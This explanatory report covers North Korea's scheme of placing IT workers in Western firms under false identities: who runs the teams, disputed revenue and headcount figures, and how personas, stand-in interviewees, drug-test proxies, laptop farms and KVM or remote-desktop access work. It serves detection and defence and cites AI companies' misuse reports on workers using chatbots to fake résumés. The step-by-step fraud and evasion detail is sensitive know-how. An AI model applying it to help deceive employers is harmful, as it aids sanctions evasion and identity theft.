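# North Korean fake remote IT workers in Western technology firms, and whether AI developers would catch them

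## What the scheme is, who runs it and how large it is

North Korea earns foreign currency by placing software developers in remote jobs at foreign companies, under other people's names or invented ones. Each developer belongs to a team controlled by a North Korean ministry, army bureau or party office, and most of the salary goes to the state. The employers, many of them in the United States and Europe, believe they have hired an ordinary remote developer. Technology firms were the first well-known targets, but Okta, a company that sells login and identity software, reported in *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech* (2025) that finance and health care companies now face the same applicants.

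The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) and the *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which eleven governments issued together in July, describe the usual placement in the same way. A worker in, say, a Chinese border city takes a stolen American identity and forges documents to match it. The worker applies for jobs in bulk, sometimes paying freelancers to send the applications. If the employer asks for a video interview, a paid stand-in may take it. The employer then posts a laptop to the new employee's supposed home, usually called a laptop farm, where somebody keeps it online for a fee while the worker controls it from abroad. The worker does the job or passes it to a cheaper freelancer. The employer pays the salary into the bank account of another helper, who keeps a cut and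 sends the rest to a foreign account, from which it eventually reaches the agency behind the worker's team.

In this field, *IT worker* means only a North Korean who holds or seeks remote work abroad under a false identity, directed by the North Korean state. A *persona* is the complete false applicant, including the name, documents, work history, photographs and online accounts. A *facilitator* is a person outside North Korea who helps, for example by lending an identity, attending an interview, hosting a laptop or moving money. A *false hire* is anyone who works under an identity that is not their own, whether or not North Korea is involved. Employers need this wider term because they often cannot tell who is doing the work. According to the FBI, IT workers now subcontract entire jobs to people in South Asia and West Africa, so the person doing the work may not be North Korean. An *insider*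 is a person the company has given access to its systems, which includes a false hire from the first day of work.

### Sanctions and the move to remote work

North Korea (officially the DPRK) was selling programming abroad long before the pandemic. The fullest account is *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven states including the United States, South Korea and Japan. The report traces one software company, Ryugyong, to China by 2012, and describes developers from another, Chonsurim, who freelanced for the same American software firm for eight years until November 2024. Some of the early work was done openly. North Korea Tech's *Hundreds of North Korea IT workers abroad earning money* summarised a report by the UN Panel of Experts, which then monitored the sanctions for the Security Council, on computer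 engineers who did legitimate jobs overseas while the state siphoned off their wages.

Two UN Security Council resolutions made this labour illegal in 2017. Resolution 2375 bars member states from giving North Koreans work permits unless the Council's sanctions committee approves. Resolution 2397 gave them until December 2019 to send home, with limited exceptions, all North Koreans earning income on their territory and the officials who oversee them. Both duties fall on the country where the worker is, so if an American company unknowingly pays a North Korean developer in China, China must send the developer home. The governments that issued the July 2026 alert warn that the payment may still break domestic law in the United States, Japan, South Korea and elsewhere.

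North Korea closed its borders against COVID-19 in January 2020, only weeks after the deadline, which left some workers stranded in China and Russia, according to Radio Free Asia's *100,000 North Koreans work abroad, earning US$500 million a year*. Employers then began hiring people they never met. Kim, a defector and former IT worker, told Fortune (2025) that the minimum earnings target was $5,000 a month until the remote-work boom, when it doubled. That fits the current quota reported by the MSMT, at least $10,000 a month per worker.

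Remote work also made it less important for the workers to be abroad. North Korea has been expanding its capacity to house IT workers in Pyongyang, Sinuiju and Rason, and Chinese and Russian telecommunications companies have worked on its internet connections. A worker in North Korea can earn about as much as one overseas and is not subject to any repatriation order. However, workers based there rely more on facilitators to get jobs and to get paid, which gives investigators more opportunities to disrupt the scheme.

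### Who runs the teams

Various state, military and party bodies run the teams, according to the MSMT, and no single agency is in charge. Most of these bodies are already under UN sanctions for their part in the weapons programmes. The front companies below are examples.

| Parent body | Its other business | Company or unit with IT workers | Known locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions Industry Department | Ballistic missiles, oversight of the nuclear programme | Ryugyong Technology Company | China, Russia |
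| Second Academy of Natural Sciences | Weapons research | Sangsin Trading Corporation | Laos |
| Ministry of Atomic Energy Industry | Day-to-day running of the nuclear weapons programme | Korea Mangyongdae Computer Technology Corporation | Shenyang and Dandong, China |
| Ministry of National Defence, Bureau 53 | Arms sales | Chonsurim Trading Corporation | Laos |
| Ministry of National Defence, Bureau 61 | Not stated | Chinyong Information Technology Cooperation Company | Russia, Laos, China |
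| Office 39 of the Workers' Party | Foreign currency for the leadership | Kyonghung Information Technology Exchange Company | Dandong, China |
| Ministry of Public Security | Illicit procurement, through the same company | Amnokgang Technology Development Company | Russia |
| Reconnaissance General Bureau | Foreign intelligence and most of the hacking units | 722 Liaison Office | Not stated |

The 313 General Bureau, a part of the Munitions Industry Department that absorbed much of the old state computer centre in 2015, has more IT worker companies than any other body. Some IT worker companies also seek military parts themselves. Ryugyong's staff in China had diagrams of missile guidance circuitry and tried to buy propellers, batteries and cameras for drones. The MSMT thinks the pay of Ryugyong's developers probably helped fund this procurement.

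The teams are small and live together. Kyonghung's fifteen people share the dormitory of a clothing factory outside Dandong and build gambling websites in groups of four, typically for $5,000 plus a monthly maintenance fee. Chonsurim housed at least eight workers in an apartment complex in Vientiane, where the experienced ones taught newcomers English and technical skills before rotating out. Each team has a manager, who is responsible for meeting the monthly quota and supplies the identity documents and payment accounts. The Ministry of State Security monitors some of the overseas teams to prevent defections.

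Most of the IT workers abroad are in China. MSMT members gave Beijing details of four delegations in 2024 and saw no sign that it acted, though China sent home groups of up to a few hundred North Korean workers of all kinds that year. Russia has the second most and may be catching up. In early 2025, Russian companies had contracts for more than 40,000 North Korean labourers, including between 350 and 1,800 IT workers, many of them due to arrive on student visas.

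Workers keep very little of what they earn. The FBI estimates that the North Korean government receives 85 to 90% of the revenue. One MSMT member said that workers owe half of their income to the organisation that runs them, though the amount varies, and that further cuts for the government, partners and superiors can leave them with 5 to 10% of the gross. The two accounts roughly agree, because the organisation is itself part of the state. Some workers have to make up the payments with their own money.

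### One scheme, several names

Security companies track the IT workers under different names. CrowdStrike uses Famous Chollima, Microsoft uses Jasper Sleet, and Palo Alto Networks uses Wagemole. Each company defines its group from the accounts, machines and intrusions it sees, so the groups overlap but are not identical. Anyone who adds up figures from reports on all three will count some people more than once.

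The names also blur a distinction that matters to employers, between North Koreans who apply for jobs and those who act as recruiters. The IT workers deceive the employer and, at least at first, want the salary. In the campaign that researchers call Contagious Interview, North Korean recruiters approach real developers, particularly in the cryptocurrency industry, and send them a coding exercise containing hidden malware. The aim is theft, and the job seeker is the victim. Famous Chollima is CrowdStrike's name for the IT workers, but researchers at Cisco Talos have used it for a group that spreads the kind of malware seen in Contagious Interview.

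There is evidence of links between the IT workers and North Korea's hacking groups. The MSMT reports that one IT worker in Russia, who used the persona Naoki Murano, may be connected to Contagious Interview, whose parent body it lists as unconfirmed. It also names an IT team manager who built a cryptocurrency game to steal players' credentials, apparently the same game that Microsoft attributes to the hacking group Moonstone Sleet. It is unclear how typical these cases are. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), an outside review by a publication that specialises in North Korea, faults the MSMT for leaving open whether the collaboration is ad hoc or systematic. It also suggests that IT workers who turn to crime need not share the hacking units' intent or skill. An employer who finds a North Korean IT worker on the payroll therefore cannot tell from that alone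 whether a hacking unit has been inside the network.

### How many workers, how much money

Published estimates run from about a thousand people to a hundred thousand. Most of the spread comes from counting different things.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | People | Revenue per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel of Experts, September 2023 | IT workers abroad | 3,000 to 10,000 | Not in this estimate |
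| UN Panel of Experts, March 2024 | IT workers abroad and in North Korea | About 3,000 and 1,000 | $250–600 million |
| MSMT, October 2025 | IT workers abroad and in North Korea | 1,000–2,000 and 450–1,200, early 2025 | $350–800 million, for 2024 |
| US Treasury, March 2026 | IT worker schemes | No figure | Nearly $800 million, for 2024 |
| FBI, October 2026 | IT workers | "Thousands" | No figure |
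| South Korea's National Intelligence Service | Everyone in the state's cyber divisions, 2024 | 8,400 | No figure |
| One UN member state, through the Panel, March 2024 | North Koreans working abroad in all trades, 2023 | About 100,000 | About $500 million |

None of the revenue estimates comes with a method an outsider could repeat. The MSMT attributes its headcount and revenue range to information from participating governments and does not explain how those governments arrived at them, though it calls the headcount conservative and expresses high confidence in it. The rows are also less independent than they look. The MSMT cites one member's estimate for 2021 of 3,000 workers abroad and 1,000 at home, the same numbers the Panel gave in 2024. A single government quite possibly supplied both, in which case the Panel's figure was already some years old when it appeared. Likewise, the "nearly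 $800 million" in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* is the top of the MSMT's range, and the United States is a member of the MSMT, so the figure should not count as an independent estimate.

The Panel's estimates of 4,000 workers and $250–600 million a year imply that each worker earns between $5,200 and $12,500 a month, which is close to what defectors and investigators report. The MSMT's figures are less consistent with each other. Its country-by-country counts add up to between 1,600 and 3,100 people, including those in North Korea. At the $10,000 a month that it gives as the average wage overseas, they would bring in roughly $190–370 million a year, which barely reaches the bottom of its revenue range. To earn $800 million, even 3,100 workers would need to average more than $21,000 a month each. Some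 individuals do earn that much, and the MSMT mentions some who make $100,000, but such a high average is hard to reconcile with the quotas. Either the headcount is too low, which the word "conservative" allows for, or the upper revenue figure is too high. The lower half of the revenue range looks safer.

The trend is just as uncertain. NK News reported the Panel's upper estimate of 10,000 IT workers abroad, and the MSMT's later count is at most a fifth of that. Repatriations and the shift to working from North Korea would explain part of the difference, but a stricter way of counting would explain it equally well. The MSMT treats the wide ranges as a sign of how hard these workers are to count. It estimates that revenue fell modestly in 2024.

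The figure of 8,400 comes from South Korean intelligence, which put the same workforce at 6,800 in 2022. It includes cryptocurrency thieves and military hackers as well as IT workers. It is a rough upper limit on the number of IT workers only if they all belong to the divisions it counts, and they may not, because many of the parent bodies in the MSMT's account are weapons or trading organisations.

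The figure of 100,000 is an estimate of all North Koreans working abroad, not just remote IT workers. NK News explained that a member state gave it to the UN Panel, and that it covers about 40 countries and trades that include construction, hospitality and medicine. ChinaFile attributes nearly the same pair of numbers, 100,000 workers and $500 million, to the US government. Tom's Hardware's *North Korean fake IT army of 100,000*, which covered an investigation by the security teams of IBM and Flare, wrongly described all 100,000 as IT workers. Divided among 100,000 people, $500 million is $5,000 each per year, far too little for IT workers, who each have to bring in $10,000 a month.

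### Has nearly every Fortune 500 company hired one?

The best-known claim about the scheme's reach comes largely from one man, Charles Carmakal, chief technology officer of Mandiant Consulting, the Google-owned firm that companies call in after a breach. According to CyberScoop (2025), Carmakal said at the 2025 RSAC security conference in San Francisco that hundreds of Fortune 500 companies had hired North Korean IT workers, and that every Fortune 500 company had received at least dozens of applications from them. He added that nearly every chief information security officer he had discussed the problem with admitted to hiring at least one. The Record reported that these officers came from "many" Fortune 500 companies but gave no number.

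The third statement rests on private conversations with people who were not a random sample, since a security chief who talks to Mandiant about North Korean workers is more likely than most to have found one. Carmakal had given a narrower figure, "dozens of Fortune 100 organizations", in a LinkedIn post that Cybersecurity Dive quoted. By August 2025, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) was reporting, without the earlier qualifications, that nearly every Fortune 500 company had hired a North Korean.

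Court records are the other evidence cited for infiltration of the Fortune 500. *Thousands of North Korean IT workers have infiltrated the Fortune 500* (Gerut, 2025) describes thousands of engineers at these companies, and in August Fortune (2025) cited court records for "hundreds" of Fortune 500 employers. The counts that prosecutors have published do not clearly support that figure. In three of the larger US cases, they listed over 300, more than 100 and over 60 companies, only some of which belong to the Fortune 500. These counts are good evidence for hundreds of American employers of all sizes.

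DTEX, a company that monitors its customers' staff for insider threats, reports a much lower figure. It found North Korean infiltration at 7% of its customers, according to SC Media's *Widespread Fortune 500 firm infiltration conducted by North Koreans*. This figure is at least a share of a known group of companies. But it includes only cases DTEX detected, and DTEX's customers are not the same group as the Fortune 500, so it does not disprove Carmakal's claim.

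It is possible that nearly every large company has hired one of these workers. One IT worker in Laos worked for at least three US companies in the same month, so two or three thousand workers could fill enough jobs to reach most large companies over several years. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that practically every large company gets these applications and a substantial number have hired someone. The claim that nearly all of them have is an extrapolation from what security chiefs told one consultant.

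### North Korea's denial

North Korea rejects the accusations. On 4 August 2026, four days after the eleven governments issued their alert, a foreign ministry spokesperson told the state news agency KCNA that the warning was a political accusation meant to tarnish the country's image, and criticised the MSMT by name. The spokesperson also called it "illogical" for the owner of the world's biggest cyber force to complain of cyber threats from others. As reported in the Straits Times' *North Korea says US-led cyber threat warnings are bid to smear its image* (2026), the statement disputes the accusers' motives but does not address any particular team, company or payment. North Korea had responded similarly to the earlier UN Panel report, denying its contents before it was published.

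The denial's objection to the sources has some merit. The governments behind the MSMT are adversaries or critics of North Korea, and much of their evidence is intelligence that nobody else can inspect. Some of the evidence can be checked, though. Analysts outside government found an exposed North Korean cloud server holding the working files of animators who posed as people of other nationalities and drew for HBO Max, Amazon and several Japanese studios.

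## How a worker gets hired under a false identity

Employers usually split the checks on a new developer among several people. A recruiter reads the résumé, a manager holds the interview, an engineer sets the coding test and an outside firm runs the background check. Each assumes that the others are dealing with the same person. In this scheme, one person may supply the name, another may appear on the call and a third may write the code. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) therefore describes the problem as one for human resources, recruiting, immigration compliance and contractor oversight as well as for security staff.

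Much of the detail on how a cell divides the work comes from two infiltrations. In June 2025 an IT worker applied for a job at Nisos, an American company that investigates hiring fraud for clients. Nisos played along for several months, in cooperation with law enforcement, and mapped a cell of 22 people. It describes its findings in *People, Process, Personas* and *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation*. *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (2026), by the researcher Hayden McKenzie, describes another cell, whose members invited McKenzie into their two Slack workspaces without realising who they were dealing with. Nisos sells protection against this kind of fraud, and McKenzie withholds some details for privacy reasons, so outsiders cannot fully check either account.

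### Obtaining an identity

A worker can steal an identity, invent one or rent one from a willing owner. The Nisos cell mostly used real people's details, which it took without permission or bought from brokers for $20 to $200 per item. Before using a name, members checked that the Social Security number was valid and looked the person up in public records. An employer's background check includes much of the same information, so the cell could discard the identities most likely to fail before any employer saw them.

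The cell that McKenzie watched mostly invented people. Its shared workbook had room for about 1,200 female identities in eight countries. The cell had filled in birthdays hundreds of rows ahead of the names, as a stock for future use, so only some of the entries can have been active applicants. A ninth sheet, labelled "US_REAL", held the home addresses, bank details and credit scores of three real American women. An invented identity is enough for an email address or a freelance profile, but getting on an American payroll requires a Social Security number that belongs to a real person, which is probably why the cell kept a few real identities. A single worker can also use many identities. In the BBC's *North Korea sent me abroad to be a secret IT worker*, a defector whom the article calls Jin-su recalls using hundreds of fake IDs over the years.

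Rented identities are harder to detect because the real owner can help the worker. The Nisos cell looked for Americans in financial distress on Reddit, Discord and adult webcam sites, and offered some of them half the salary. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, ran a marketplace for identities. Heiner's *From North Korean IT Workers to IT Recruiters* describes workers who use GitHub and the freelance site Upwork to recruit both knowing and unknowing collaborators. The FBI warns that workers commonly pose as East Asians who need a temporary presence in the United States or Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine.

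The identity documents also have to show the right face. The Nisos cell obtained driving licences in other people's names, probably state-issued according to Nisos, and altered the photographs to match whoever would attend the interview or drug test. Microsoft has seen IT workers use a face-swapping app to put their own faces into stolen documents, and CyberScoop reports that several personas sometimes shared the same AI-generated photo. The employer then has a valid number, a clean record and a licence that matches the face on the screen. These show that somebody of that name exists, but the employer wrongly takes them as proof that the applicant is that person.

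### Building a work history

The persona then needs accounts, former employers and people to vouch for it. McKenzie followed a new recruit, who used the name Jasmine, through her first three weeks in the cell. Within days she had a persona and a quota of accounts to build in two to three weeks. Her colleagues used ChatGPT to write the persona's biography, including a university, a home address and a timed five-minute introduction for interviews. They generated employment histories from a fixed prompt that included the rule "No U.S. companies". McKenzie says this was because a North American employer would struggle to verify jobs held abroad.

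In its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), Anthropic describes similar habits among IT workers using its AI model, Claude. The workers used Claude to write career histories and project portfolios, and to look up cultural references that would make a persona convincing. In one of the report's simulated prompts, the user asks for a description of a former job in simple English, without words typical of AI. In another, the user asks which country a persona's university is in.

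Members of the cell Nisos described used their personas to confirm each other's employment, and some personas served as references or emergency contacts for several applicants. The cell had also built a website for a fictitious company that could confirm past jobs, although Nisos saw no sign that anyone had used it. An employer who calls a reference may not reach somebody independent of the applicant, because the applicant chooses the reference and supplies the phone number.

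Online accounts are the weakest part of the persona because platforms keep banning them. McKenzie's cell calls its attitude to constantly rebuilding them "injogogi spirit", after a dish of pressed soybean residue that North Koreans ate during the famine. Renting also solves this problem. The FBI reports that IT workers pay to use facilitators' social media and professional networking accounts, which often contain years of genuine activity. A recruiter who finds an old account therefore can't assume that it belongs to the applicant.

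### Applying in volume

A cell loses little when an application is rejected, so it can apply for almost everything. Between December 2024 and September 2025, the Nisos cell sent at least 166,893 applications and received at least 76 offers. It also took part in more than 21,645 interviews, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *North Korea IT fraud cell flooded US firms with 167,000 bids*. Nisos gives the conversion rate from application to offer as 0.35%, but that is the rate per interview. The rate per application is about 0.05%, or one offer for every 2,200 applications. The interview count is surprisingly high, at about five per member every working day for nine months, so it probably includes short screening calls.

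Another team received nine offers from 1,000 applications, about twenty times the success rate of the Nisos cell, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Using AI to Answer Interview Questions and Alter Faces*, which summarises a year of tracking by the Wall Street Journal. That team may have been more selective, or the two counts may cover different things. Neither figure measures how many offers turned into jobs that lasted.

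Even the lower rate can be profitable. The security company Flare obtained internal documents from systems it believes IT workers operated. Flare's *Code Names, Fake Personas, and Iranian Recruits* (2026) describes one job offer of $125,000 a year. Before taxes and helpers' fees, that job alone would cover a worker's monthly quota of $10,000.

Teams use templates and cheap labour to apply for jobs at this pace. Recorded Future's *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations* links at least 22 invented personas to applications at more than 1,100 companies. Salivio (2026), in *North Korean-linked fraud targets 1,100 remote jobs*, puts the peak at 60 applications a day across at least eight recruitment platforms. In the cell Nisos described, team leads set priorities and tracked results on a dashboard, while software adapted each résumé to the advertisement. According to the FBI, other teams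 pay freelancers to apply by hand to as many jobs as possible.

More than 70% of the roles the Nisos cell pursued were for developers and engineers, and technology companies accounted for 42.6% of its successes. The cell avoided cybersecurity roles, where colleagues might have noticed something wrong. Other teams have widened their search. TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes* reports that the security company Huntress has seen applications for jobs in healthcare, sales and marketing.

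Each employer sees one application, closely matched to its advertisement, and may take the match as a sign of interest in the job. The pattern is obvious only to someone who can see the other applications, usually the recruitment platform.

### Callers and developers

The interview is the first step at which someone has to speak as the persona. McKenzie's cell therefore divides its members into callers and developers. The *callers*, chosen for their spoken English, attend interviews and client meetings as the persona, and the developers do the technical work.

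Jasmine, a caller, introduced herself to a colleague as "a new female dev" but soon had to correct herself, because she had no technical skills and had never done an interview. Within days, the cell still had her speak with a client's chief executive. Developers who already had contracts with the same client were to do the technical work. Jasmine was one of three women in the cell. Its member list shows nine active members in the Chinese cities of Shenyang and Dalian.

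An employer who interviews a caller learns something about the caller's English and preparation, but a different person may write the code, and that person is not always an expert. Two of the cell's developers billed the client's customers for work on Okta and Auth0, two login products, although one of them told colleagues that he had no experience with Auth0.

McKenzie names an American staffing agency, MageHire, as the front for this cell. The agency advertises AI automation and backend engineers for start-ups. McKenzie concludes "with high confidence" that its chief executive, a US citizen, is the cell's facilitator. By this account, he places members with clients under false identities and makes excuses when a placement fails. He and the cell share a Slack workspace that has carried about 190,000 messages since July 2022. The North Koreans keep another workspace for themselves.

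One researcher inferred this identification from the cell's conversations, and it is unclear how much the chief executive knew. The cell apparently shared a member list with him that presents its members as Chinese, Japanese and Russian, so he could have placed people under false names without knowing they were North Korean. The team lead also calls the shared workspace "my client's slack", which fits an American middleman at least as well as a company the cell controls.

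A client that hires through such an agency assumes that the agency has vetted its own people and may never see the workers' identity documents. Microsoft advises employers to be particularly cautious with workers supplied by staffing companies.

### Interviewees from third countries

Some teams now hire people abroad to take interview calls for them. The July 2026 *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers*, issued by eleven governments, warns that workers increasingly use third parties to create accounts, attend interviews, and even meet employers in person. Employers are often advised to insist on seeing the applicant, but that check fails when a stand-in comes to the meeting.

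Flare's documents describe an IT worker, code-named Sea, who maintained the persona of Jack Long, an American developer. After hiring Hasan, a developer in Iran, Sea rewrote Long's résumé to match Hasan's skills and applied for more than 100 jobs a day in Long's name. Hasan took the calls that followed. Recruits like him also solve the coding problems in technical interviews. A stricter test would not help the employer, because the test already measures the recruit's ability accurately, and the employer's mistake is about who will do the job afterwards.

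Flare counted at least 14 named Iranian recruits, at least two of whom received formal offers from US employers. The recruiters told candidates that they would work under someone else's identity, and rejected some for poor English. In one offer letter from August 2024, they promised $500 a month for a part-time "Interview Associate", rising to $2,700 once the recruit had secured a job. One recruiter, working from a machine on a North Korean internal network, claimed to have moved to the United States in 2016.

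NBC News brought the practice to wider attention in September 2026. *北, 서방 IT기업 위장취업 위해 외국인 대리면접까지* (홍, 2026), a Korean summary of NBC's report, lists stand-ins from Iran, Syria, Lebanon and South Africa. It links the change to tighter identity checks, because some employers now ask candidates to make movements on camera that would expose an AI filter. The report's count of Iranians comes from Flare, so it does not independently confirm that number. It is also unclear whether one of the countries is South Africa or Saudi Arabia. NBC lists South Africa, but a worker's log in Flare's documents mentions hiring in "Iran, Syria and SA", which Flare reads as Saudi Arabia.

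Tighter checks may have encouraged the practice, but they cannot be the only reason for it, because Flare found one recruiter researching Iranian, Syrian and Lebanese developers as early as May 2024. Sanctions or payment restrictions keep skilled developers in these countries out of Western jobs, and that alone would make them attractive to recruiters.

### Prompted answers, altered faces and altered voices

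IT workers who take the interview themselves can use AI to hide what they do not know. Members of the Nisos cell overlaid ChatGPT's answers transparently on the video call so they could read them while appearing to look at the interviewer. They also used apps to practise their accents. In other interviews, an American facilitator sat in front of the camera while an IT worker supplied the technical answers remotely.

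The applicant to Nisos itself, supposedly an AI architect in Florida with more than ten years of experience, was less convincing. Mascellino (2026) reports in *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* that the résumé copied the job advertisement almost word for word and listed tools that did not exist at the time of the jobs. In the interviews, the candidate's eyes moved across the screen as if reading. When the interviewers asked how a hurricane they had made up had affected the candidate's home, the candidate reported light rain and wind. Nisos had investigated these schemes for clients since 2023 and knew what to look for. An ordinary hiring manager might well have put the eye movements down to nerves or notes.

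Applicants can also use software to change how they look and sound. Microsoft has observed voice-changing software that masks accents during remote interviews, according to SecureWorld's *AI Is Now a Full-Lifecycle Weapon*. The Financial News' *Are you sure?* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation, describes AI avatars in interviews at European companies. The team that the Wall Street Journal followed also altered faces.

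These reports show that workers use the techniques, but not how often or how well the techniques work. The demand for human callers suggests that altered video has limits, because a team with a reliable artificial face and voice would have less reason to pay an Iranian engineer or reject one for poor English. Whether the team uses altered video or a human caller, the employer is mistaken to assume that a live conversation shows both who the applicant is and what the applicant knows.

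### Clearing the paperwork

After the offer, the employer or its contractor checks documents and sometimes asks for a drug test or fingerprints. The Nisos cell paid Americans $300 to take a drug screening, and the FBI has seen IT workers pay for urine tests and fingerprint submissions. The laboratory tests a real sample from a real person with matching identification, so it can't detect that somebody else did the interview.

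Flare's documents record both failures and successes at this stage. One worker noted that a job at a large US telecommunications company would end that week because of a fingerprint test. Another passed the background checks for the $125,000 job at an American enterprise software company and received the laptop. A third was completing onboarding at a community credit union, including the I-9, the federal form new employees use to prove they may work in the United States.

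Fingerprints are a serious obstacle because, unlike a licence or a reference, they are tied to a person's body and not just to a name. They work best against stolen and invented identities. If an American willingly lets the worker use their identity, that American can give their own fingerprints and pass the check, even though they do not intend to do the job.

### Who does the work afterwards

Hiring does not settle who will do the job. Nisos found three arrangements in its cell, and the other investigations add two more.

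| Who appears as the employee | Who does the work | How they share the pay | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| American facilitator | IT worker | Roughly half each | Nisos |
| IT worker | The same IT worker | No outside partner takes a share | Nisos |
| IT worker | Outside freelancer | The freelancer gets part of the salary | Nisos, FBI |
| Caller within the cell | Developers in the same cell | Not stated | McKenzie |
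| Recruit in a third country | IT workers | $1,500 a month for attending meetings, in one pitch | Flare |

The subcontracting that the FBI describes is growing. Most of the freelancers are in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or neighbouring countries and get a fraction of the salary. Subcontracting lets one North Korean worker hold more jobs at once, and means the scheme is no longer limited by how many developers North Korea can train.

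Subcontracting removes many of the clues that would point an employer to North Korea. The freelancer may be a competent developer who has never heard of the scheme and takes the IT worker for an ordinary client. Even so, the FBI says no other country organises employment fraud on this scale. The July alert suggests watching for signs that several people share one account, such as different people replying at different times of day.

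### Do the workers depend on AI?

Anthropic's 2025 report makes the strongest claim about AI in this scheme. Anthropic examined accounts it linked to IT workers and concluded that the workers depended completely on AI in technical roles and did not seem able to write code, fix problems or communicate professionally without Claude. If that is right, North Korea no longer needs to give workers years of elite training before they can hold an engineering job.

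Frontend development (building the parts of a website or app that users see) made up 61% of the accounts' activity. General programming and scripting accounted for 26%, interview preparation for 10%, and backend development (work on servers and databases) for 3%. About 80% of the use was consistent with holding a job, so AI seems to matter more for keeping a job than for getting one, at least among these users.

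The figures cannot establish complete dependence, because the sample contains only people who used Claude and leaves out IT workers who code without help or with another company's model. Anthropic found the accounts through public reporting and shared intelligence, and looked at what their users asked. The percentages also measure activity rather than the number of people, so a few heavy users could account for much of it.

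The sample itself has a similar problem. People mostly ask for help with what they find difficult, so their questions reveal gaps in their knowledge but little about what they can do alone. Anthropic's simulated examples include a user who does not know how to check whether a programming language is installed, which suggests a beginner. Another wants to set up Kafka, a system for moving data between programs, on a cluster of servers, but an experienced developer could reasonably ask about that. If cells share accounts, some of the basic questions may come from callers like Jasmine, whose job never required them to code.

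Other evidence points to a wide range of ability. The governments behind the July alert say that IT workers often have high-level skills, and Flare describes them as anything from very competent to inefficient. North Korean developers also held long freelance contracts before capable language models existed. But McKenzie's developer, who had no Auth0 experience, shows that a cell will take on work its members don't know how to do. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that AI lets some workers win and keep jobs they are not qualified for. It is unknown how many of the others would lose their jobs without it.

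Later reports from the AI companies have not settled the question. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes AI as speeding up the work while people still choose the targets and make the decisions. This claim is more modest than Anthropic's and better fits the division of labour in the two infiltrated cells.

OpenAI has been more cautious about identifying the users behind such accounts. Its *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) and a second case study (2025) describe banned ChatGPT accounts whose behaviour resembled that of IT workers. OpenAI could not determine the users' nationalities, and some in the second case may have been contractors. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) lists eight case studies, and none of their titles mentions IT workers.

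In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic also says that technical sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind a hacking operation. Similarly, good code from a new employee reveals little about who wrote it, and an employee's heavy reliance on AI does not show that they are North Korean.

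## Laptop farms, remote access and the routing of pay

An employer posts a new developer a laptop and expects it to connect from the developer's home, so an IT worker in the Chinese city of Dandong cannot give their real address. A VPN can disguise the worker's location by routing the connection through a server elsewhere, but security teams recognise many of the internet addresses that commercial VPN services use, and somebody still has to receive the laptop. A laptop farm keeps the laptop in an ordinary house in the right country, on a home internet connection, with someone there to switch it on. The FBI describes private homes as "non-alerting locations" for the employer's equipment.

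### From the worker to the company network

The worker, who is abroad, often connects to the farm through a VPN or a rented server, so even the farm's equipment does not record a Chinese or Russian address. The employer's logs do not cover this part of the route because it involves no company equipment.

The connection then passes through the facilitator's home router to either a program on the employer's laptop or a small device plugged into the laptop. The employer can detect this step only from traces on the laptop. The FBI has seen some workers buy a separate laptop and connect through it to control the employer's.

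Once connected to the laptop, the worker logs in with the persona's password. The employer's records show a normal login by a known user, on the laptop the company issued, from a residential internet address in, say, Nashville. These entries are correct because the laptop is in Nashville, but the employer wrongly assumes that the employee is there with it.

Before the worker can start, a facilitator at the farm has to unpack the laptop, log in with details the worker has passed on from the employer, and set up remote access. The facilitator then turns the laptop on each morning, according to *North Korean agents pretending to be IT guys* (Gerut, 2025).

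The delivery address can be a better clue than anything in the network logs. An indictment of New Jersey facilitator Zhenxing Wang and several people abroad describes a persona called "William D." who took a job at a Californian defence contractor in January 2024 (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025). He told the contractor he lived in Georgia and supplied a forged Georgia driving licence, but declared on his I-9 form that he lived in California. The contractor then sent his laptop to New York.

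### Remote desktop software and KVM devices

The simplest way to control the laptop is with remote desktop software, which IT departments also use to fix employees' computers. The FBI's examples include AnyDesk, TeamViewer, RustDesk and Chrome Remote Desktop. A *KVM-over-IP device* (KVM stands for keyboard, video and mouse) is a small box that does the same job from outside the laptop. It plugs into the laptop's video and USB ports, sends the screen image over the internet, and relays the worker's typing and mouse movements to the laptop. TinyPilot and PiKVM are two common models.

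| | Remote desktop software | KVM-over-IP device |
|---|---|---|
| What the facilitator does | Logs in and installs a program | Plugs in cables |
| What the laptop records | The installation and the running program | A keyboard, a mouse and an external display |
| Where the screen picture travels | Out through the laptop's own internet connection | Out through the device's own connection to the home router |
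| Innocent explanation | The company's own technical support | A docking station or monitor |

Employers can block remote desktop programs or search for them, although finding one is weak evidence if the company's own support staff use it. A KVM device leaves fewer and more ordinary-looking traces. The laptop may record the device's maker or model, but some devices let the owner change those details. The device also works while the laptop is starting up and does not need permission to install software, which helps if the employer has locked the machine down. However, somebody has to buy the device and connect it.

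The FBI also reports that workers connect through OBS Studio, a free program for recording and streaming video, with a plug-in called VDO.Ninja. An employer who finds OBS on a developer's laptop might reasonably assume the developer uses it for demonstrations.

Facilitators sometimes use a KVM device and remote access software on the same laptop. The defence contractor that hired "William D." also hired a "Christopher M." in February 2024 and sent his laptop to a host in California. Kejia Wang, who managed the hosts, texted the host the login details and asked for screenshots of the machine, but said not to install remote access software yet. On 12 March he told the host to attach a KVM device, and on 30 March the host installed remote access software. The contractor fired "Christopher M." a few days later, and Wang had the laptop sent back.

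The indictment does not explain why Wang wanted to wait. He may have expected closer checks in an employee's first weeks. If so, the group was inconsistent, because Zhenxing Wang had installed two remote desktop programs on another of the contractor's laptops within two weeks of its delivery.

### Matthew Knoot's farm in Nashville

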